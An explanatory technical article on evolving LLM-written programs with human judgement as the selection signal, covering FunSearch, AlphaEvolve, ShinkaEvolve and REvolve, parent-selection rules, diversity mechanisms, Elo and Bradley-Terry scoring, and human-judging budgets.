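# Evolving LLM-written programs with human judgement as the selection signal

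## What does it mean to evolve programs, and where do people come in?

Evolving programs means searching for software by repeatedly varying programs and selecting among the results. In the form that has spread since 2022, a large language model (a system such as GPT-4 or Gemini, trained on text and code) writes many variants of a program, another program usually scores them, and the model uses the better ones to write the next batch. In a much smaller body of work, people instead of a scoring program watch what the variants do and pick the ones they prefer.

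Suppose someone wants a program that animates a walking figure. A model writes eight versions. Two of the figures fall over immediately, one slides along without moving its legs, and the rest walk, some more gracefully than others. The person watches all eight, picks the two best and gives their code back to the model, which writes eight new versions based on it. After a few rounds the figure may walk rather well, even though nobody wrote down what walking well means.

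Each of the eight programs is a *candidate*, which means the code together with its score and any comments on it. The *population* is the set of candidates that the search keeps and draws parents from. Many systems split it into separate islands to keep it varied. *Selection* determines which candidates survive and which become parents. The model creates a new candidate by *mutation*, changing one parent, or by *crossover*, combining two or more parents, such as the stride of one figure with the arm swing of another.

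Selection normally uses a number called the candidate's *fitness*. The *evaluator*, which can be a test program, a simulator, a model or a person, assigns that number. The person in the example is a *human judge*, and picking two candidates out of eight gives a crude fitness of one to each of the chosen two and zero to the rest. Finer scores are possible, such as the Elo ratings used in chess.

A simulator could judge the figures instead, by measuring how far each one gets in ten seconds, and the search could then run all night with nobody watching. But distance is a *proxy*, a measurable signal used in place of the quality the person wants. For example, a very tall figure can cover some distance just by toppling forwards.

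The example is close to a real experiment in *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022), in which a language model rewrote Python programs that build two-dimensional robots out of point masses and springs. One starting program placed four masses at the corners of a square and a fifth in the centre, then joined them with springs, three of which pulsed. A physics simulator ran each robot for a fixed time. Fitness was the distance the robot's centre of mass moved along the ground, so no person chose between the robots.

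### Why random edits to code mostly fail

Genetic programming, the older field that evolves code, relied on random edits for most of its history. In *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking* (2014), a typical example, mutation makes small random changes to a program and crossover combines parts of different candidates.

Code is hard to improve through small random changes. A small change to the weights of a neural network usually changes its behaviour slightly, but as Lehman and colleagues point out, edits to code are discrete and a single one can change everything the program does. The number of possible edits is also enormous, and *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) gives character-by-character mutation as an example of a combinatorial explosion. Genetic programmers therefore tended to work in small, purpose-built languages, so that a random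 change had a reasonable chance of producing something useful. They picked the functions, variables and control structures by hand, which limited what could evolve.

Changes that only work together are even harder to find by random mutation. If a random edit has a one in a hundred chance of repairing a given bug, the chance of repairing two at once is about one in ten thousand, and the chance of repairing five is about one in ten billion. Lehman and colleagues tested a similar case by planting up to five bugs, four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor, in a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. A single mutation had to fix every bug. The success rate of classical mutation fell exponentially as the number of bugs grew, and with all five it never succeeded in 100,000 trials. A small language model with 300 million parameters could still repair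 all five in one step.

That model was trained on "diffs", the records of changes that programmers save on sites such as GitHub, each with a short message describing its purpose. Given a program and a message, it predicts the change. For the walking robots, the researchers used messages as vague as "Small change to make_walker function", and the model proposed edits that a programmer might have made. The bug test probably overstates its ability a little, since programmers fix misnamed variables all the time. General-purpose models do not need this special training, and the ones Lehman and colleagues tried with suitable prompts did better on the same test.

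Results on ordinary software are more mixed. In *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models*, Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2023) generated several types of edit for JCodec, a Java project, with 1,000 edits of each type. GPT-3.5, given a moderately detailed prompt, produced 292 edits that changed the code and passed every unit test. Random insertions produced 166, and randomly copying, deleting, replacing and swapping statements produced 91. At those rates, a batch of eight would contain about two working programs from the model and one from random insertion. With a bare prompt, GPT-3.5 produced no working edits because none of its output was valid Java.

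But many of the model's 292 successes were repeats. Only 154 were distinct edits, slightly fewer than the 161 from random insertion. When Brownlee and colleagues searched for edits that made the code faster, the largest saving, 508 milliseconds, came from a classical statement edit, compared with 395 milliseconds for the model's best edit.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and its failure rate is a poor guide to current ones, but the repetition also appears in newer models. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had recent models, chiefly Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, rewrite a program 300 times in a row without selection, so any narrowing had to come from the edits themselves. In 87% of these chains, over 93% of the edits led back to a program structure that the chain had already visited. The remaining variation was mostly in details, such as "left" in place of "right".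 Random edits in the same small language did not converge comparably.

Selection does not stop the repetition either. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 automatically scored runs in four different systems and found that about 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier. All of this evidence comes from searches without human judges. Repetition seems likely to matter more when people do the judging, because near-duplicates take up their attention, which is scarcer than the computing time an automatic evaluator would use.

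LLMs have not made classical genetic programming obsolete. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025) compared PushGP, a classical system, with GPT-4o on 25 programming tasks. When GPT-4o was given both a description and worked examples, the two systems together solved 23 tasks, but several of those were solved by only one of the two. In earlier work by the same group, the classical system solved more tasks when both had only examples of inputs and outputs. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, and here it wrote each program in one attempt, without evolution, so we can't infer much from the result about today's evolutionary loops.

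The classical setting produces too many candidates for a human to judge. PushGP kept a population of 1,000 for up to 1,200 generations, or as many as 1.2 million programs in one run. Watching a 30-second clip of each would take more than a year of nonstop viewing.

### From genetic programming to AlphaEvolve

At first, language models did not reduce that number. Evolution through Large Models (ELM), the system behind the walking robots, tested 1,024,000 candidates per run. It showed that a language model could mutate programs written in an ordinary programming language, and in a domain that its training data did not cover. It produced hundreds of thousands of working walkers from a handful of starting programs that barely worked. Gurkan and colleagues credit it with opening the field.

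FunSearch followed in December 2023, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023). It paired a language model, whose weights were left unchanged, with an automatic evaluator to work on problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. The main example was the cap set problem, which asks how many points can be chosen from a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. The search evolved only a short function that ranks the points by priority. A fixed program then added points in that order, skipping any that broke the rule, and the size of the resulting set was the function's score. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any previously known, using on the order of a million samples from the model.

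People did not score programs in FunSearch, but they did read the results. On a related problem, the researchers noticed that an evolved function treated the coordinates in a highly symmetric way. They restricted the search to symmetric solutions and got further than before. "When I study them, I learn something," team member Alex Novikov says of the evolved solutions in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). Genetic programming has not traditionally been good at producing readable code. *Choose Your Programming Copilot* (2021) describes its code as often bloated and difficult to understand.

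AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind released in 2025 as the successor to FunSearch, works on entire files rather than one function and can optimize several scores at once. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that it found a new procedure for multiplying four-by-four matrices of complex numbers and a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources. They also report that it needs only thousands of samples, where FunSearch used millions. The tasks differ, so this is not a clean comparison, but the fewer candidates a search needs, the more plausible it becomes for people to look at them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists similar open-source systems that soon followed, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

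### When a person has to be the judge

In AlphaEvolve, people define what they want and the system works out how to get it. Defining it can be most of the work. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which looks at how people use AlphaEvolve, subject experts spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before the search moved towards valid solutions, even though success on these problems could be expressed as a formula. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the need for automatic scoring is a limitation, and that it puts tasks requiring manual experimentation out of their scope.

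Human judgement is useful when people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. Driving is the standard example. Most passengers can tell within a minute whether a driver is good, but few could turn that judgement into a number a computer can calculate. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) was designed for such cases and is one of the few published systems in which human preferences decide which programs survive.

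REvolve evolves *reward functions*, which are pieces of code that score how good each action of a reinforcement-learning agent (software that learns by trial and error) was. A reward function for driving might add points for staying on the road and subtract points for jerky steering. From many such scores, the agent learns a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. People then watch short videos of the policies driving in a simulator and choose between them. Their choices determine the fitness of the reward functions that produced those policies.

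Hazra and colleagues write the aim as

R* = argmax_R E[F(θ)]

where R is a reward function, θ is one recorded drive by a policy trained on R, and F is the score people give it. The search is for the R with the highest expected score. Most of machine learning would attack such a problem by calculus, working out which small change to R would raise F and making it. That is impossible here, because F exists only as people's reactions and has no derivative. Evolution needs no derivative. It only needs to know which candidates did better.

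An expert could instead write F as code. Hazra and colleagues argue that anyone who could write a good measure of driving could about as easily write a good reward function, and would not need the search. This seems right for driving, but the argument is weaker in general. It is easy to check whether a robot hand has opened a door, but it may be hard to devise the sequence of small rewards that would teach it to do so. Here automatic scoring is the sensible choice, and the argument for human judges depends on what the check leaves out, such as whether the movement looks natural or safe.

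Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which AI companies use to make chatbots more helpful and safer, also starts with people comparing outputs. Their comparisons train a reward model, a neural network that predicts what people would prefer, and further training changes the language model's weights so that its outputs score higher on that prediction. In the evolutionary method, the comparisons are used to choose among readable programs, and the weights of the model that wrote them don't change. (REvolve does train the weights of its driving policies, but on a reward function that anyone can open and read.) Hazra and colleagues consider this readability an advantage where safety is critical. They also see an advantage in not having to train an extra model on a large collection of preferences. The drawback is that somebody has to look at every new candidate, whereas a trained reward model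 can score any number of new outputs by itself.

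## How does one round of the search work?

One round of the search takes a few programs out of a database, shows them to a language model, scores the program that the model writes in response, and stores the result for later rounds. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the systems that followed them differ in the details, but they share this outline:

```
put a starting program and its score in the database
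repeat until the budget runs out:
    island   = choose_island(database)
    parents  = choose_parents(island)       # better scores, better odds
    examples = other_good_programs(island)
    prompt   = task + parents + examples + their scores and comments
    child    = model.write(prompt)          # an edit or a full rewrite
    if child is broken or a near-duplicate: skip it
    score, comments = EVALUATE(child)       # tests, simulator, model or person
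    insert(child, score, comments, island)
    now and then: exchange programs between islands
return the best candidates
```

EVALUATE can be a test suite that returns a number in a fraction of a second, or a panel of people who watch a video and vote on it an hour later. The loop runs with either, but several of its parts work well only if scores arrive quickly and in large numbers.

### From the database to a new program

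The starting program has to run, but it can be very crude. FunSearch's search for cap sets began with a function that gave every grid point a priority of zero. For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve also mostly started from a simple program, though Novikov and colleagues got better results for some matrix sizes by adding a few of their own ideas to it.

AlphaEvolve's users put special comment lines around the parts of the code that may change, and everything else stays fixed. ShinkaEvolve, from the company Sakana AI, uses the same markers. It checks each edit and asks the model for another if code outside the markers has changed (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025, *ShinkaEvolve*).

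The prompt always contains at least one parent. FunSearch shows the model two functions from the same island, sorted from worse to better and labelled version 0 and version 1, followed by the header of an empty version 2 for the model to complete. Nothing in the prompt explains why version 1 did better, so the model has to infer this from the code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two functions gave better results than one, with diminishing returns beyond two.

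AlphaEvolve's prompts are much longer and can include several earlier programs with their scores, the output of the current program, and background material such as equations or whole papers. ShinkaEvolve's prompts combine one parent program with some of the top-scoring programs, some random ones, and written feedback from the evaluator. Every few generations, a model also summarises which strategies have worked, and later prompts include the summary.

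There is some evidence that written feedback helps. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to evolve programs that land a simulated spacecraft, with a population of ten. They compared three ways of prompting, each with about 45 calls to the model. Programs from a FunSearch-style prompt landed successfully 22% of the time, and programs from a method with five specialised prompts did so 16% of the time. The success rate was 40% with a third method, which told the model how the landings had gone, how they had failed and what usually matters in such a task. Average scores varied widely across the five runs of each method, and the third prompt also contained hints about the task that the others lacked, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the feedback.

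If feedback does help, human judges can contribute more by writing comments than by only voting. A comment such as "the left leg drags" gives the model something to fix, whereas a vote only shows that another figure was better. The commercial version of AlphaEvolve already accepts such comments. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, an evaluator can return short pieces of text, preferably no more than ten, along with its scores to help the model with its next attempts.

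The model then writes the new program. AlphaEvolve normally has the model make targeted edits by quoting the lines to replace and supplying new ones. For short programs, it can have the model rewrite the whole program instead. ShinkaEvolve uses edits, rewrites and crossover with another program from the archive.

Both systems can use several models in one search. Novikov and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce occasional better ones. ShinkaEvolve calls a model more often if its programs have recently improved on their parents. It gives extra weight to big improvements, so a model that produces one large improvement among many failures can be called more often than a model that produces steady small ones.

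### Scoring, storing and stopping

Many new programs aren't worth evaluating fully. FunSearch discards any that crash, run too long, use too much memory or return an invalid answer. AlphaEvolve can also test programs in stages, starting with small, easy cases and moving on to harder ones only if the early results look promising. Staging matters a lot because a full evaluation of a single program can take on the order of 100 hours of computing.

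Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describes three gates. The first checks a program's syntax and looks for security problems without running its main logic. A program that fails gets a huge penalty and goes no further. The second gate runs functional tests and counts how many the program passes. Only working programs reach the third, which measures what the user wants to improve, such as speed.

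Counting the tests a program passes gives a nearly working program a higher score than one that fails almost all of them, so the search can improve programs gradually. But Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends a plain failure score for any incorrect program, however fast it is or however few resources it uses, as the main defence against programs that game the metric. Partial credit seems most useful early in a search, when hardly any programs work, and riskier once many do.

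The gates are just as useful when they filter programs before a human judges them. In the earlier example of eight walking figures, two fell over immediately. A gate that uses a simulator to detect falls would remove those two, so the judge would only have to watch six.

A program that passes the gates goes into the database with its score and comments. FunSearch keeps every correct program until it resets the island, while ShinkaEvolve keeps an archive of fixed size, so new programs eventually replace old ones. This process has no built-in end point, so in practice the search stops when the budget runs out. By default, Google's service stops after 100 programs or 24 hours.

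Large systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve run asynchronously rather than in rounds. FunSearch typically ran 15 copies of the part that calls the model alongside 150 evaluators, and each started its next job as soon as it finished the last one. People mostly judge in batches, so a search with human judges tends to run in rounds.

### How scores turn into parents

FunSearch uses a rule called Boltzmann selection, which gives candidate i the probability

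p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where s_i is the candidate's score and T is a "temperature" that controls how much differences in score count. Suppose four figures walk 8, 7, 5 and 2 metres, and the search has to choose a parent at a temperature of 4 or of 1.

| Figure | Score (metres) | Probability at T = 4 | Probability at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 40.4% | 70.4% |
| B | 7 | 31.5% | 25.9% |
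| C | 5 | 19.1% | 3.5% |
| D | 2 | 9.0% | 0.2% |

Over twenty draws, D has about an 85% chance of becoming a parent at least once at T = 4, and about a 3% chance at T = 1. If the search draws two parents independently, it picks the same figure twice 31% of the time at T = 4 and 56% of the time at T = 1. A high temperature therefore gives unusual candidates more chances to become parents, but it also uses many model calls on weak ones. A low temperature improves the leader quickly, but the population soon consists mostly of the leader's descendants.

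FunSearch doesn't settle on one temperature. It uses

T = T₀ · (1 − (n mod N) / N)

where n is the number of programs in the island, and T₀ and N are constants. With T₀ = 4 and N = 100, the temperature starts at 4, falls to 1 by the time the island holds 75 programs, and jumps back to 4 at 100. The search alternates between exploring widely and concentrating on its best programs.

This rule is sensitive to the units of the score. If someone recorded the same distances in centimetres and left the temperature T at 1, figure A would be the parent almost every time. With vote shares between 0 and 1, the preference for higher scores is weak, and a figure with every vote is only about 2.7 times as likely to become a parent as a figure with none. Anyone who uses human ratings in a loop built for test scores has to choose the temperature again.

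One of ShinkaEvolve's rules avoids the problem by using only rank. The probability of choosing a candidate is proportional to r^(−α), where r is the candidate's rank, with 1 the best. With α = 1, the four figures get 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%, whatever the units. At α = 0 they all have the same chance, and a very large α almost always selects the best. This seems to suit human judges, who can often rank candidates without being able to measure how much better one is than another.

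Another ShinkaEvolve rule is based on both a candidate's score and how often it has already been a parent. It first gives each candidate a weight between 0 and 1 using the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + e^(−λx)), where x is the candidate's score minus the median score and λ sets how steep the curve is. It then divides the weight by one plus the candidate's number of children. With λ = 1 and no children for any candidate, figure A has a 46% chance of being chosen. Once A has four children and the others still have none, its chance falls to 15%, and B becomes the most likely choice. This helps keep the search from wasting a lot of effort on a good program that it can't improve any further.

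### How the search keeps its options open

Parent sampling can't restore variety that the population has lost. If every surviving program descends from the same early success, raising the temperature only changes which descendant goes into the prompt. Islands help by keeping some families of programs apart.

FunSearch starts each island with a copy of the user's program and lets the islands evolve separately. Every four hours, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. ShinkaEvolve instead lets programs migrate occasionally between islands, but keeps each island's best program in place because the islands might otherwise soon resemble each other.

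Both designs rely on scores being comparable across islands. This holds when every island uses the same test suite. But if a different group of people picks its favourites on each island, the winners may differ greatly in quality, and nobody can tell which island is doing worse until someone compares candidates across islands.

MAP-Elites is another way to protect variety. The designer divides the possible programs into cells by chosen features, and the archive keeps the best program found so far in each cell. For walking figures, the features might be height (short, medium or tall) and number of legs (two or four), which makes six cells. A new tall figure with four legs competes only with the best tall, four-legged figure so far. It can survive even if all the short figures walk better, and one of its parts may later prove useful in a short figure. AlphaEvolve's database draws on both MAP-Elites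 and islands, though Novikov and colleagues describe the combination only in outline.

MAP-Elites could suit human judges rather well, because placing a new program takes only one comparison, with the program currently in its cell. A computer would have to be able to measure the features that define the cells. Otherwise, the judge would have to sort programs into cells as well as compare them.

As a further safeguard, FunSearch groups the programs within each island that get the same scores on every test input. It picks a group by its score, then picks a program from that group, preferring shorter code. If 50 of the 60 programs on an island have identical scores, they count as one option when FunSearch picks a group.

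By then, however, FunSearch has already evaluated all fifty. ShinkaEvolve tries to catch repeats earlier. It converts the changeable part of each new program's code into a list of numbers and compares that list with those of the other programs on the island. If the similarity to any of them exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, ShinkaEvolve uses a language model to judge whether the difference is meaningful, and doesn't run the program if it isn't. Language models repeat themselves so much that a search with human judges should probably copy this feature first. However, it compares code, and two very different programs can produce walks that look the same to a viewer.

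Scoring programs on several measures can also add variety. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve often did better on the measure they cared about when it optimised others as well. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to have different structures, which gives the model more varied examples to work from.

*GEAR* (Jeddi, Le and colleagues, 2026) tried keeping a population even in a search that tests only about a hundred programs. Its baseline was AutoResearch, a program by Andrej Karpathy in which an AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the code for five minutes, and keeps the change only if it beats the current best. GEAR instead keeps several programs, including the best performer, one that uses little memory, and one that takes a clearly different approach, even if it scores slightly worse. The agent can build on any of them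 or move an idea from one to another.

After 100 experiments, all three versions of GEAR had overtaken the baseline, a search that keeps only one program, which had stopped improving early. This suggests that keeping even a small population of programs is worthwhile when the number of experiments is small enough for people to judge. But the comparison covered only one task, which had an exact automatic score, and it doesn't show whether evolution beats asking the model for 100 independent programs.

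### The main systems in 2026

The designs of Romera-Paredes and colleagues, Novikov and colleagues, and Lange and colleagues differ most in how much information they give the model and how many programs they need.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One short function | Marked parts of entire files | Marked parts of a program |
| Population | Islands; the worse half restarts every four hours | Islands combined with ideas from MAP-Elites | Islands with occasional migration and a fixed-size archive |
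| What the model sees | Two programs in order of score | Programs, scores, outputs and background material | A parent, top and random programs, written feedback |
| How it saves on evaluation | Discards programs that fail or run too long, after running them | Tests in stages of increasing difficulty | Rejects near-duplicates before running them |
| Programs needed | About a million | Thousands | 150 in its main example |

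OpenEvolve is an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, so it matches AlphaEvolve on most of these points. Lange and colleagues name both among the systems closest to their own.

ShinkaEvolve's 150 programs were attempts to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. Lange and colleagues report that ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's solution within those 150 attempts. The score for this problem is exact and quick to compute, and other tasks may need far more attempts. Still, the team's other experiments were also short. One evolved a procedure for solving competition mathematics over 75 generations, and another improved competitive programming solutions over 50.

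By July 2026, Google had made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026). Its uses so far have results that a computer can measure. For example, the logistics company FM Logistic credits it with a 10.4% improvement in warehouse routing, in a testimonial that Google Cloud published.

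The models have changed a lot since the original experiments. Google's service used Gemini 3.8 Flash by default for searches created from 29 September 2026, and Gemini 4 Argon was due to become the default on 26 October. Users can also combine two models, and can have the service draw some parents from the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate matches or beats on every measure.

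The FunSearch method is still in use, although Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* labels it "legacy". IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and physics, describes a newer implementation that mathematicians can apply to their own problems by editing a short configuration file.

The customer has to supply the evaluator. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* lists the models, the database and the part that builds prompts as the parts Google provides. In a Google tutorial, a program on the user's computer fetches each candidate, scores it and sends back the result. AlphaEvolve receives only numbers and text, so the service would work the same way if a customer collected them from people.

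### What has to shrink when a person is the evaluator

The rest of the service, however, is poorly suited to human judges. Google advises customers to make sure the same program always gets the same score, which no panel can guarantee. It also advises against yes-or-no scores because they give the search too little direction, but picking favourites produces scores of that kind. If no scores arrive for two hours, or five in some regions, the search pauses until someone resumes it, so it would pause every night after the panel went home.

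Automatic scoring can be slow or expensive. An evaluation that takes 100 hours of computing may well cost more than a few people's time. But AlphaEvolve can split the work among many machines, which avoids the fatigue and scheduling problems of human judges.

Automatic scores can also measure very small improvements. On the circle problem, AlphaEvolve raised the best known total from 2.6340 to 2.6358, an improvement of 0.07%. No one could see that difference by looking at the two arrangements. If people judge the candidates by eye, the search will stop getting useful guidance much earlier, once the candidates look about equally good.

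The size of the problem is easy to work out. Let H be the total time people can spend watching, t the length of one viewing, and k the number of people who see each candidate. They can then judge H / (k·t) candidates. If each round produces B new programs, the search lasts R rounds, and people see a share q of the programs, then

B × R × q = H / (k·t)

Suppose five people can each watch for four hours, the clips last 30 seconds, and three people see each clip. The group has 72,000 seconds of viewing time and each candidate takes 90, so they can judge 800 candidates. Google's default of 100 programs would take two and a half hours of viewing in total, and ShinkaEvolve's 150 would take less than four. The Google service's maximum of 100,000 would take 2,500 hours, or 500 per person, and FunSearch's million would take 25,000 hours. These figures leave out breaks and the time people need to decide.

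If people can make 800 judgements in total, the search could produce 8 programs in each of 100 rounds, or 40 in each of 20 rounds. It could also produce 100 in each of 80 rounds and show people only a tenth of them.

A small batch cannot hold much variety. Splitting eight programs across four islands, for example, leaves only two on each. An archive of earlier candidates helps because they can still be used as parents without anyone judging them again.

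Cutting the number of rounds limits how far the search can get, because many improvements build on earlier ones. AlphaEvolve's fast matrix multiplication program took 15 successive mutations, so a ten-round search with one mutation per round could not have reached it by the same route. Newer models may make more progress with each mutation. More rounds also take longer. If the panel meets once each working day, 20 rounds take four weeks and 100 take nearly five months. Google's service limits a search to seven days.

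Any of these plans must also allow for failed runs. Only 4 of FunSearch's 140 attempts at the eight-dimensional cap set problem found the record set. Google Cloud's *Use case implementation guidelines* warn that most interesting problems need more than one run. If a panel uses all its 800 judgements on one run and that run gets stuck, it has none left for another.

Showing people only some of the programs is therefore the most attractive way to save the judges' time, at least at first. Filtering out crashes, falls and near-copies does the search little harm and might remove a large part of each batch. Any further filtering has to choose automatically among working programs, and the search then depends on how good those choices are. If the filter ranked the figures by distance walked, for example, the judges might never see a slow one with a graceful stride.

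## How do human judgements become a fitness score?

A judge who has watched a walking figure can rate it, compare it with another figure, tick boxes on a form or write a comment. Ratings and choices become numbers for selection. Comments go into the prompt when the model next rewrites the program they describe, so they affect mutation rather than selection.

The table shows the maximum information, in bits, that the search could get from each kind of judgement. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

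| What the judge does | Maximum information | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Rates one clip from 1 to 10 | 3.3 bits per clip watched | Selection |
| Picks the better of two clips | 0.5 bits per clip watched | Selection |
| Picks the best and worst of eight | 0.7 bits per clip watched | Selection |
| Ticks boxes on a form | 1 bit per box | Next mutation |
| Writes a comment | No fixed limit | Next mutation |

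A rating can carry more information than a choice between two clips, but much of the extra information is about the judge. One person's 7 is another person's 5, and the same person may be stricter on some occasions than on others. Hazra and colleagues had people compare pairs of driving videos in REvolve because choosing between two clips doesn't require a scale.

The best direct evidence for comparing programs in pairs comes from a study that used a model as the judge. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) evolved C++ programs for programming contests without running any tests during the search. Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote and judged the programs. On 500 test pairs, it was 86% accurate when it compared the two programs and 59% accurate when it scored each one separately, mainly because it then scored wrong programs too highly. People may not make that mistake, so the gap could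 be smaller for them.

In ICPL, another system for writing reward functions, people pick the best and worst of a batch, which gives more comparisons than judging pairs for the same viewing time. With eight clips, the best beats the seven others and the worst also loses to the middle six, which settles 13 of the 28 possible pairs. Splitting the eight clips into four pairs would settle only four. However, the judge has to remember eight clips at once, and the picks don't show how the middle six rank against each other.

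### What comments add

REvolve's judges tick boxes for aspects of a program's driving that they like or want improved. A template joins the ticked items into sentences, which are given to GPT-4 if the program is later selected as a parent. Feedback on a program that never becomes a parent goes unused, so it makes sense to ask for feedback only after the voting.

Complaints seem to be more useful than praise. Zhou and colleagues took 306 wrong programs and had the model rewrite each one once. It fixed 15.7% of them with no feedback, 17.0% with praise alone, and 22.2% with criticism alone. With criticism, however, the model also broke 7.7% of 194 programs that were already correct, compared with 2.1% with no feedback. Feedback gathered by comparing each program with four others gave the best results, fixing 24.2% and breaking 3.1%. The critic was again a model, and these problems have right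 answers. I would expect a human comment on a style of walking, such as "the left leg drags", to help for the same reason, but nobody has run this test with human comments of that kind.

### Elo ratings

Pairwise choices still have to become one number per candidate. The simplest number is the share of comparisons a candidate has won, but that is unfair to a candidate that happened to meet strong opponents. Elo ratings correct for this. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

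E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and after the comparison A's rating changes to

R_A + K · (S_A − E_A)

where S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The constant K sets how far one result can move a rating. REvolve uses K = 32 and starts every candidate at 1500.

Suppose two new candidates, A and B, both start at 1500. Each has an expected score of 0.5, so if A wins, it gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points, and the ratings become 1516 and 1484. If B then wins a rematch, it gains 17.5 points because its expected score was only 0.454, and the ratings become about 1501.5 for B and 1498.5 for A. Each has beaten the other once, but B is ahead only because it won the later match.

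A three-point difference in Elo ratings hardly matters, but the effect of comparison order grows with more comparisons. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 comparisons between two language models and shuffled the order without changing any outcomes. The ratings were stable when one model won at least 60% of the time. When the two were nearly even, a single ordering could rank the weaker one higher. With real human votes, ratings were steady for a pair of models that split the votes 64 to 36 and volatile for a pair that split them 51 to 49. Boubdir and colleagues recommend averaging the ratings over at least 100 shuffles and using a smaller K for close contests.

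A smaller K makes ratings change more slowly. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models, uses K = 4. In the example above, that would shrink the final gap from 3 points to 0.05, but a candidate that won its first four comparisons would gain only about 8 points, compared with about 60 at K = 32. Slow ratings work for Chatbot Arena because it has thousands of votes on each model, whereas an evolutionary search may have four votes on each candidate.

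If the search uses FunSearch's rule for picking parents, a temperature of 400 / ln 10, or about 174, suits Elo ratings. The odds of picking one candidate over another then equal its odds of winning a comparison between the two, so a candidate rated 1516 is only 1.2 times as likely to be picked as one rated 1484.

### Fitting all the comparisons at once

A program doesn't change between comparisons, so there is no obvious reason why the order should count. The Bradley–Terry model avoids the problem. It gives each candidate i a strength θ_i and assumes that

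P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j)))

This is Elo's formula in different units, but the fitting method differs. A computer looks for the strengths that make all the recorded results together as likely as possible. If A and B each beat the other once, they get equal strengths, whichever won first.

Suppose A wins three of four comparisons with B. Starting from 1500 with K = 32, Elo puts A ahead by 48 points if B's win came last and by 63 if it came first. Bradley–Terry puts A ahead by 191 points on the Elo scale in both cases, which matches odds of 3 to 1. Four votes are little evidence for such a large gap, and a candidate that had won every comparison would get an infinite strength. Practical versions therefore add a small penalty on extreme strengths. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) does this and also counts a tie as half a win for each side.

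*SciArena* (2025), a platform that ranks language models by votes on their answers about scientific literature, uses Bradley–Terry because sequential Elo depends on the order of the votes. It also recalculates the ratings on 100 random resamples of the votes to see how much each one varies. An evolutionary search could do the same and treat two candidates as tied if their order often changes between resamples.

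*Tournament of Prompts* (2025), which uses Elo as the fitness in an evolutionary search for better prompts, cites work that found Elo more robust than Bradley–Terry on Chatbot Arena's votes. Both methods assume that one number per candidate is enough. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight large datasets, seven from games and one of human votes from Chatbot Arena, and rejected it on all eight. The paper also found that Elo often predicted results better than more flexible systems that can represent "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A". The flexible systems have more parameters to estimate, so they predict better only when each player has a great many games. A search with human judges will almost always have too few comparisons for that, so one number per candidate is probably the right choice even though the model behind it is wrong.

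Zhou and colleagues fit a Bradley–Terry model inside the search loop. In each round, 20 programs are each compared with four random others, the fit ranks all 20, and the search drops the bottom five. The LLM rewrites each of the remaining 15, and the top five also carry over unchanged. After three such rounds, a final round with ten comparisons per program picks the winner, for a total of 220 comparisons. With pairs of 30-second clips, one person could watch them all in three hours and 40 minutes. The five-person panel from the earlier budget has 20 hours in total, enough to give every pair five votes.

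### How many votes a choice needs

Five votes per pair buy less than one might hope. If each judge independently prefers the better candidate with probability p, a majority of n judges (n odd) is right with probability

q = Σ_{k > n/2} C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k)

With p = 0.6, the panel's accuracy rises slowly:

| Judges | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 25 | 85% |

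If each judge independently picks the better of two candidates with probability p = 0.6, a majority vote needs about 65 judges to be right 95% of the time. If p were 0.75, five judges would be right 90% of the time. If it were 0.51, even 25 would be right only 54% of the time, and p tends to drift towards 0.5 as the surviving candidates become more alike.

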